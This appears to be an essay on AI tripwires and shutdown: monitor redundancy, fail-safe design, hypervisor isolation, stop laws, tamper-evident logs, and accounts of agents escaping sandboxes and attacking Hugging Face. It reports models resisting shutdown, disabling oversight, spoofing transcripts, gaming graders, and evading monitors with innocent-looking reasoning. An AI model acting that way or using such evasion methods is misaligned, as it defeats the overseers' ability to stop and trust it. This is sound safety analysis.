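Those figures depend on the channels failing independently. Eide and colleagues estimated that the automatic Westinghouse system would fail about once in every 45,000 times a reactor needed it. About 95% of that risk came from common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several similar parts. The largest contributor was a pair of matching circuit cards, one in each half of the system. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was shut down, and staff found the fault before restarting the reactor.

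An operator can also trip the reactor by hand, and the manual signal bypasses those cards. Including the manual trip reduced the estimated failure rate by about 75%. A third matching card would probably have helped much less, since the same maintenance mistake could have disabled it. A single cause can also disable separate equipment. The NRC describes an incident in which one voltage disturbance knocked out two of a plant's four backup power supplies.

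Even a small shared weakness makes voting much less effective. Suppose 2% of dangerous events get past all four channels for the same reason, while each channel still misses 10% overall. The two-of-four rule then misses 2.2% of dangerous events, instead of the 0.37% it would miss if the channels failed independently. Adding more channels with the same weakness could not bring the figure below 2%.

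People and classifiers can share weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

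The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Even so, a reviewer who clicks through prompts all day is clearly a weak second channel.

An intelligent adversary is harder to guard against than a maintenance mistake, because it can search for a weakness that all the channels share. Four monitors that read a model's chain of thought will all miss a plan that the model never writes down, so they offer little more protection than one. The voting rule that works best against random faults may also be the wrong one against an adversary. Under a two-of-four rule, the AI has to defeat only three channels, while under a one-of-four rule it has to defeat all four.

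The best defence is to use channels that work differently. According to the NRC, the Westinghouse system measures several different quantities and has two ways of releasing its trip breakers, though all its channels still share some components. Babcock and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of containment mechanisms.

Auto mode's classifier sees only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from it so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier might therefore stop a harmful action even if the reasoning behind it looked innocent. A chain-of-thought monitor might catch a harmful action that looks innocent if the reasoning behind it doesn't. A model that could make both its actions and its reasoning look innocent would still get past both checks.

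A detector's miss rate also depends on who is trying to evade it. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. A superintelligence would presumably find attacks that neither company had thought of, and nobody can estimate the miss rate for those attacks by testing on known ones.

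### Delay

A correct alarm may still come too late. If an AI does damage at a steady rate *r*, the total is roughly

damage = *r* × (time to detect + time to stop).

In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the kill commands had run at 50 pods a second, an alarm that stopped them after 10 seconds would have saved 1,500 of the pods, and one that took 40 seconds would have saved none. An AI working ten times as fast would have finished in four seconds, before either alarm could stop it.

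Damage can happen all at once or grow faster over time. An AI can send out a password in a moment, and shutting it down afterwards won't make the password secret again. If it copied itself to other machines and the number of copies doubled every minute, one copy would become about 1,000 during a ten-minute delay.

Some remedies for false alarms increase delay. A rule that waits for two detectors to agree is only as fast as the slower detector, and a rule that waits for three blocks gives the system more time to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer security, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable if an intruder needs hours to do serious harm, but an AI may need only seconds.

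### Blocking an action or catching it afterwards

Developers can avoid the race by holding an action until the check is complete. If the detector recognises the danger, the action does no damage, however long the check takes, but the wait slows down the AI's legitimate work. For example, waiting five seconds for a second opinion could be disastrous once a mass deletion has begun, but doing so beforehand only delays the work by five seconds.

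Making every action wait for a thorough check would still be slow and expensive, so auto mode checks only actions that could do real harm. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without waiting for the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can undo the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, have to wait. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have agreed.

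Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with paid testers, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Both studies compare two ways of blocking actions, so they don't show how much worse it would have been to catch the same actions afterwards.

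An advantage of checking afterwards is that the monitor can see what happened. A harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless, and a detector that judges them one at a time could approve them all. Claude Code checks both before and after when Claude delegates work to another agent. The classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts, and can refuse it. When the agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the agent did, in case something it read had hijacked it. If the review finds a problem, Claude receives the results with a warning attached, but any harm the agent did outside the session has already happened.

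## Carrying out the shutdown

Blocking one action leaves the AI running. A shutdown has to end everything it is doing, and an AI agent is rarely a single program on a single computer. The model runs on one set of machines and its tools on others, and it may hold passwords to services its developers don't own. A complete shutdown therefore has six parts:

1. **Stop the process.** The controller freezes the program that runs the model, together with any tools and helper agents it has started. Freezing is better than deleting, because it keeps the contents of memory for people to inspect.
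2. **Revoke credentials.** Developers cancel every password, key and access token that the AI used or could have read.
3. **Cut the network.** This stops the AI from sending out data or giving orders to other machines.
4. **Cut the power.** This works even if the AI has taken over the software that was supposed to freeze it, but it erases the working memory.
5. **Secure the weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Developers lock the files and check what has read them.
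6. **Find other copies.** The same model may be running elsewhere, with or without its developers' knowledge.

An automatic controller can carry out the first three steps within seconds, and people can reverse them if the alarm was false. It makes sense to save the memory before cutting the power, unless the AI keeps running after those three steps.

An incident in July 2026 showed why stopping the process isn't enough. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found key material that earlier agents had left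 behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because a key still works after the agent that found it has been stopped.

The same incident involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, so stopping one would have achieved very little. Finding every copy is harder if some are hidden. If there are 20 copies and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single missed copy might be able to make more.

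### Making a failure stop the system

A simple tripwire sends a stop command when it detects danger. If the monitor has crashed, or somebody has cut its cable, no command arrives and the AI keeps running. A fail-safe design instead lets the AI run only while it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. Similarly, in many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and end the chain reaction.

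*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running AI under a hypervisor, a layer that confines a program and controls its access to everything else. The hypervisor and the administrators' control console regularly exchange a signal called a heartbeat. If either stops receiving the other's heartbeat, the system cuts the AI's power and disconnects it. If the hypervisor fails one of its own internal checks, it takes itself and the AI offline.

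Fail-safe designs cause more needless shutdowns, because every fault in the monitor stops the AI. Suppose the console sends a heartbeat every second and one in 1,000 gets lost. A system that stopped at the first missing heartbeat would stop about 86 times a day. If it waited for three missing heartbeats in a row, and the losses were independent, it would stop needlessly about once in 32 years, and it would react only two seconds later. Real losses tend to come in bursts, when a cable fails or a network is congested, so needless shutdowns would be more frequent than that.

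A heartbeat shows only that the monitor is switched on, and a monitor that has stopped reading its input could still send heartbeats for months. Developers could design the monitor to send each heartbeat only after it has scored the latest batch of actions.

### Where the monitor sits

An AI that can alter its monitor can stop the alarm and keep the heartbeat signal going. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 model had a strongly worded goal and found out that its makers planned to replace it. It tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of runs, and the rate fell below 1% without the strong wording. Apollo designed the tests to find out whether o1 could do such things, so the rates are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. They are still a good reason to put the monitor where the AI can't alter it.

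Guillotine does this with separate hardware. The AI runs on its own processor cores, and the hypervisor runs on others with their own memory. The AI's cores aren't wired to that memory, so no instruction the AI runs can read or change it. The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI's cores, read their memory and switch them off. The AI can use a network or storage device only by sending a request to the hypervisor, which gives the monitor a complete list of those requests.

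The monitor also needs its own credentials and power supply. If it logs in with an account the AI uses, revoking that account in step 2 would cut off the monitor's access during the shutdown.

A monitor outside the box needs a connection into it, and the AI may be able to get out through that connection. After the July incident, OpenAI removed many of the links between its training environments and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that its test agents discovered flaws "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. Hardware that lets data flow in only one direction would reduce this risk for logs. It can't carry a stop command the other way, so the shutdown needs a separate line, ideally one that can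 only cut the power.

People can test the monitor by occasionally planting a known dangerous event and checking that the monitor flags it. They can also compare the number of actions the machine carried out with the number the monitor scored. If the machine carried out 10,000 actions and the monitor scored 9,700, then 300 went unchecked. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

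Each checker could need its own checker. The series can end if every checker is simpler than the one before, because people can inspect and test a simple one, such as a timer connected to a power switch, far more thoroughly than a language model that reads transcripts.

### Three layered designs

Guillotine offers a choice between six levels of isolation, so that a weak signal doesn't have to lead to a drastic response:

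| Level | What happens to the AI | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It works through monitored channels | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more | Yes |
| Severed | It loses every channel, but its processors stay on for inspection | Yes |
| Offline | Kill switches cut the power and disconnect the cables | Yes |
| Decapitation | Kill switches damage the cables | Only by replacing them |
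| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines | No |

The software can move the AI to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators can also change the level. Three of them must agree to tighten it, and five to loosen it. An AI would therefore have to win over five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need five to prevent a tightening, because any three who remained loyal could order one. However, three careless or corrupted administrators could shut down a harmless system and then block its return.

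Mickens and colleagues describe a design and report no tests of it. The severed level looks the most useful for a tripwire, since it stops the AI from acting and preserves the evidence. The last two levels are less credible. Few companies would let a detector burn down a data centre when most of its alarms are false, and people making that decision themselves might take too long. Losing the heartbeat triggers only the offline level, which seems the right limit for an automatic response.

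*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models its defences on those of nuclear plants and collects more than 50 measures in four levels. The first is an inherently safe design, which some reactors have. The second limits the AI's abilities and includes circuit breakers that stop it if it begins to improve itself or turn against its makers. The third is isolation from the outside world, and the fourth covers attempts to stop an AI that has already escaped. Turchin expects most from the second level, just as a plant's operators put most of their effort into preventing a runaway reaction because the building and the exclusion zone around it offer only weak protection once one has started.

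He also proposes using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is about 90%, and for 10,000 uses it is about 37%. Limiting use may suit an AI that answers a few important questions, but a coding agent can take 10,000 actions in an afternoon.

Guillotine has little to offer once an AI has left the building, and this is where the emergency measures of Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, begin. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they write mainly for governments. Their measures fall into four groups:

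- Authorities trace the hardware an escaped AI is running on, for example through its internet address, and switch it off.
- Cloud providers, financial services and online job markets verify that their customers are human, which makes it harder for the AI to get money and computing power.
- Markets, power grids and supply chains have circuit breakers, so that one failure doesn't set off others.
- As a last resort, governments shut down parts of the electrical grid or use electromagnetic or cyber weapons against the machines.

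Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers, and they think tracing it might be practically impossible. They rate tracking chip shipments as technically ready, while chips that report their own location and models that run only on particular hardware are at an early stage. Tying models to particular hardware would be especially useful for step 5, since a thief could not easily run stolen weights without the right machines.

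All three designs are much more useful before an AI escapes than after. If a tripwire fires late, its operators may have only the measures on Barnett and colleagues' list, and the last of those would harm a great many people unconnected to the AI.

### What a halt costs

Stopping a system that people depend on may do far more harm than stopping a research model, which wastes some computing time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders who had been given Mythos 5 to protect important systems. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July, almost three weeks later. No tripwire was involved, but the case shows that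 when a stop mechanism can't separate one group of users from the rest, an order to cut off some of them can end up cutting off all of them.

A sudden stop can also be dangerous. An emergency stop can injure people riding an escalator, and a chemical plant has to shut down in a particular order. An AI that moves a hospital's records to a new database could leave half of them in each system if it stopped midway. Developers therefore need to decide in advance what a safe state is for each job, and what will take over from the AI. If the AI was running a set of valves, an ordinary controller could take over and hold them where they are.

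How much people depend on a system also affects when operators should shut it down. In the earlier example, where a miss did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, stopping was worthwhile if an alarm had more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If people come to rely on the system so much that a needless shutdown does 50 times as much harm as before, the limit rises to nearly 5%, and operators would be right to ignore many alarms they used to act on. A fallback that prevented nine-tenths of that harm would lower the limit to about 0.5%. Keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready therefore improves safety by letting operators use a more sensitive tripwire.

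### Do models let themselves be shut down?

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025), from Palisade Research, reports the best-known experiments on whether models resist being shut down. The researchers gave models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

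In the first trials, which Chin summarises, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to "allow yourself to be shut down", it prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Resistance was more common when Palisade told models that they would never run again. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate.

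Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had been told to finish the problems and then learned that a shutdown would prevent this, so it may have treated the script as just another obstacle. In their own tests, clearer instructions removed the effect. In October 2025, Palisade told models that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell but did not disappear in every model, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs.

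Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the resistance in most models, but not in Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading if the question is whether models want to survive, but it is less comforting for someone building a tripwire. A model that misunderstands its instructions keeps running just as a defiant one does, and real instructions are often unclear.

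Palisade ran a similar test with a robot in December 2025. The robot still showed some resistance even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Chin notes that the researchers consider current models too weak at planning independently to preserve themselves in any serious way.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) was a larger study that inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. It tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two-thirds of the recordings came from standard benchmarks and the rest from real developers' sessions. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. This removes one weakness of earlier tests, in which a sensible model might have taken the request for a trick.

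With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The benchmark with the most failures, Terminal-Bench 2, also shows how much the check matters:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
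| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

For the last column, Biyani and colleagues planted a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, again without a signature check. Anyone who can edit such a file can switch off a model that obeys these requests. Gemini obeyed most of the fake requests and nearly all the real ones, whereas Qwen ignored every fake request and almost half of the real ones. Thirty-two requests per model are too few for a precise ranking, but the results suggest that without authentication, some models differ mostly in how readily they treat a message as genuine.

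In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had used the signature check to confirm that the request was genuine. Some models cited the unfinished task as their reason for delaying. Kimi received a warning about its computing budget that included an order to stop immediately, but treated it as a reason to hurry. On the benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

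These results don't strictly replicate Palisade's, because Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop, whereas Palisade tested whether they would interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Grok 4.6's low rate therefore doesn't prove that xAI fixed what Palisade found in Grok 4. Both experiments also left the shutdown partly up to the model, which a tripwire shouldn't do. A tripwire may first ask the AI to save its work and stop, which is useful if the AI is in the middle of something delicate, but a separate controller should cut the AI off a few seconds later, whatever it answers.

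### The stop of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on a search task in which it had to identify the writer of a blog post from biographical clues. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent tested its network access when its searches failed, found a gap in the filtering, and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a trial question and then 18 more, 14 containing clues from the task and four about ways to reach more of the web.

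Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was much better than in July, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers and, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, the company didn't learn of the attack until a week later.

The training run should have stopped automatically, but it kept going, and staff became unsure whether it was supposed to have stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A working automatic stop would have shortened the incident by about 150 minutes, compared with at most 15 minutes for instant detection.

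OpenAI's report explains that its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was true, but neither guaranteed that anything would stop the model after an alert.

The staff's confusion is the most instructive part, because a reviewer who sees an alert but no shutdown might reasonably conclude that the system has judged the event to be minor. Perez describes the same hesitation in a fatal accident. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and for more than 20 minutes people walked past without pressing the stop button beside them, though anyone was allowed to press it. He died ten days later. For an AI system, a standing rule could help. If an alert should have stopped the run and hasn't, the first person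 to see it would stop the run before investigating.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though training had already correctly penalised the model's actions. It also added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access.

OpenAI resumed training other frontier models on 1 October, having improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it had used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI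 fixed these flaws and reported no remaining way online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. This reduces how often the automatic stop has to work, but isn't evidence that it will work next time. OpenAI could get some evidence from regular drills, in which it triggers the tripwire on harmless runs without warning staff and times each shutdown. By the rule of three, 300 independent drills without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

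The precautions are expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to spend less on a mechanism it hopes never to use, which is one argument for a legal duty to maintain it.

### Laws that require a stop

The best-known duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

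Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but Perez points out that it rarely settles who may do so and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. It also assumes that a person will stop the system, so a company could comply without having a tripwire.

Other countries have done less or been vaguer. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. In the United States, a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress has not enacted a federal law on stopping AI systems. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam.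 Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

He also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, they found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Incident reports may leave out stops that took place, so the true share could be lower. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, people mostly lacked the authority to order one in cases of economic or informational harm, and the technical means in cases involving AI agents.

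Perez proposes that the law require a working stop at every site where someone could halt an agent, and let authorities order the companies that run the underlying infrastructure to halt an agent in an emergency. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence that justifies a stop. The emergency power would matter most in step 6 of a shutdown, because a developer can switch off its own machines but has no authority over a copy running on someone else's machines.

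## Inspecting the records and deciding whether to restart

A shutdown gives developers time to find out what happened, but they can do so only if they were recording the system before it set off the tripwire. They then have to decide whether to restart it, and if the record is poor, they are close to guessing.

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the event. For an AI agent, that means storing:

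- everything the system received, including files, web pages and messages from other agents;
- everything it wrote, including its reasoning text;
- each tool call, with its result and the exact time;
- a snapshot of the system's state, which covers the version of the weights, the settings, the contents of memory and the files it was working on;
- the monitor's scores and alerts, and what staff decided to do about them.

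Small gaps in records can make a lot of work for investigators. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers studied the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The transcripts they used gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so they had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

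Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed this duty, among others. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not cover internal evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

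### Making the record hard to alter

An AI that can edit its own log can remove the evidence against it. The recorder should therefore run outside the AI's environment and copy each event to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Developers can also link the entries in a hash chain, which makes later changes visible if someone gets into the storage anyway.

Each entry gets a hash, like the fingerprints the original Tripwire program stored for each file, but here the hash covers both the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

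*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent opens the task file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, agent contacts an outside address | 7c1e | b95a |
| 3 | 14:04, agent submits its answer | b95a | 20d4 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to "agent reads the manual". Anyone who recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, e3f7 instead of b95a. The intruder can replace the stored hash with e3f7, but entry 3 still contains b95a. Updating entry 3 to match changes its hash too, so the intruder has to rewrite every later entry.

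An intruder with full control of the storage could do that. Developers therefore need to send the latest hash to a separate machine at short intervals. If that machine holds 20d4 and the rewritten chain ends in a different hash, they know someone has altered the record. They also need the separate copy to detect deletion of the last few entries, because the remaining chain would still look valid.

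The agents in the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with their own messages. They communicated through an improvised message board where anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. Signatures have to be checked, as hash chains do, and METR also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking its signature.

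A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. METR found at least 96 transcripts out of about 1,300 (roughly 7%) in which agents had made the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases it found were small tests like this, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, and its search had missed at least one known case.

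OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published the same day, states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both may be true if OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded what each agent requested and what came back. Such a log would still be wrong about what the machine had done, and a hash chain would have preserved the error. To catch it, developers need to compare the log with a second record from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate machine that logs network traffic.

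### Replaying the event

With a good snapshot, developers can load the system as it was before the event, give it the same inputs and see whether it does the same thing. They can also change one detail at a time. If an agent attacked a server after reading a message from another agent, they could remove the message and run the agent again. If it no longer attacks the server, the message probably contributed to the attack.

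Replaying a run exactly is difficult. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so developers must save the random numbers as well. Even then, tiny differences in how parallel processors add up numbers can change a word, and one changed word can alter everything that follows. Without an exact replay, developers have to run the system many times and count how often it misbehaves. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of 200 has about a 61% chance of not misbehaving in any of 100 replays.

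The system's surroundings also change after an incident. Hugging Face has revoked the stolen credentials, and nobody could easily recreate the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that were all reacting to one another. A model may also recognise that a replay is a test, and replaying means running a system that has just done something dangerous.

Securing the model can make replay impossible. OpenAI encrypted the research model responsible for most of the attack and restricted access to it. METR couldn't question the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This was reasonable in the first weeks, but it meant investigators could study only what the model had already written.

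Replaying a monitor is much safer, because developers can run it on old transcripts without restarting the agent. OpenAI did this with its "auto-review" model, which checks an agent's riskier actions, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The next incident, or transcripts that nobody used to improve the monitor, would be a better test. Developers would also need to know how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged on the same days.

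### When the record is written for its reader

An AI that expects people to read its logs might use them to influence those people. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation about log messages that "hack the brains" of whoever reads them. They admit this may seem unlikely but suggest that a tripwire might need to censor the details of what set it off.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a stricter arrangement, in which developers seal the AI off completely while it works and look at what it produced only after shutting it down. Conitzer warns that the AI might still design its work to trick them into reactivating it outside its sandbox. He suggests that an AI might try to influence events after its own shutdown because it thought there was some chance of people looking in earlier.

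Milder forms of this already exist. OpenAI found that agents in the July incident had written text and planted code meant to hide their cheating from the automated grader. There was little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. But people increasingly rely on AI to read these records, and an AI reader may be easier to influence than a human.

METR's investigation shows why people need help reading the records. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them all. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. This took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

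The researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

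Censoring the free text in the record would reduce such influence, but it would also remove most of the evidence about why an agent acted as it did. Investigators could still learn what the agent did from times, file names and network addresses. A compromise is to give the full text to a few readers who have no power to restart the system, and only their findings to the people who do. Using another company's model as the AI reader would also help, since it is less likely to share the tendencies of the model under investigation.

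### What the Hugging Face records showed

The attack happened from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises created by outside researchers. Agents that were supposed to work alone found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. From there they reached the internet, and eventually Hugging Face's production servers.

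Hugging Face and OpenAI had to combine their records before either knew who was responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first revealed the intrusion. The company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved. OpenAI was still unaware of its own part in the breach when it asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

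On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. Investigators preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Without the preserved files, OpenAI might have treated its alert as an internal matter for much longer.

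METR later received two main sets of data, a copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts, which included their unedited reasoning. The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries, which METR assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest were copies of Sol.

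Understanding the attack required more than one agent's transcript. METR matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and found that one agent had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents passed these assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with that one agent. A tripwire that examined each agent separately would have had trouble detecting a campaign of this size.

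The records also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs of a sandbox the agents used. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, a sensible inference from actions alone. METR could also read the agents' reasoning and messages, and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

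Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden flag for each task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

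OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's explanation seems better supported, at least for the attack, because many of the agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference affects what OpenAI should fix, because hiding the solutions better would remove the temptation for an agent that wanted answers but wouldn't stop one that wanted to deceive the scorer.

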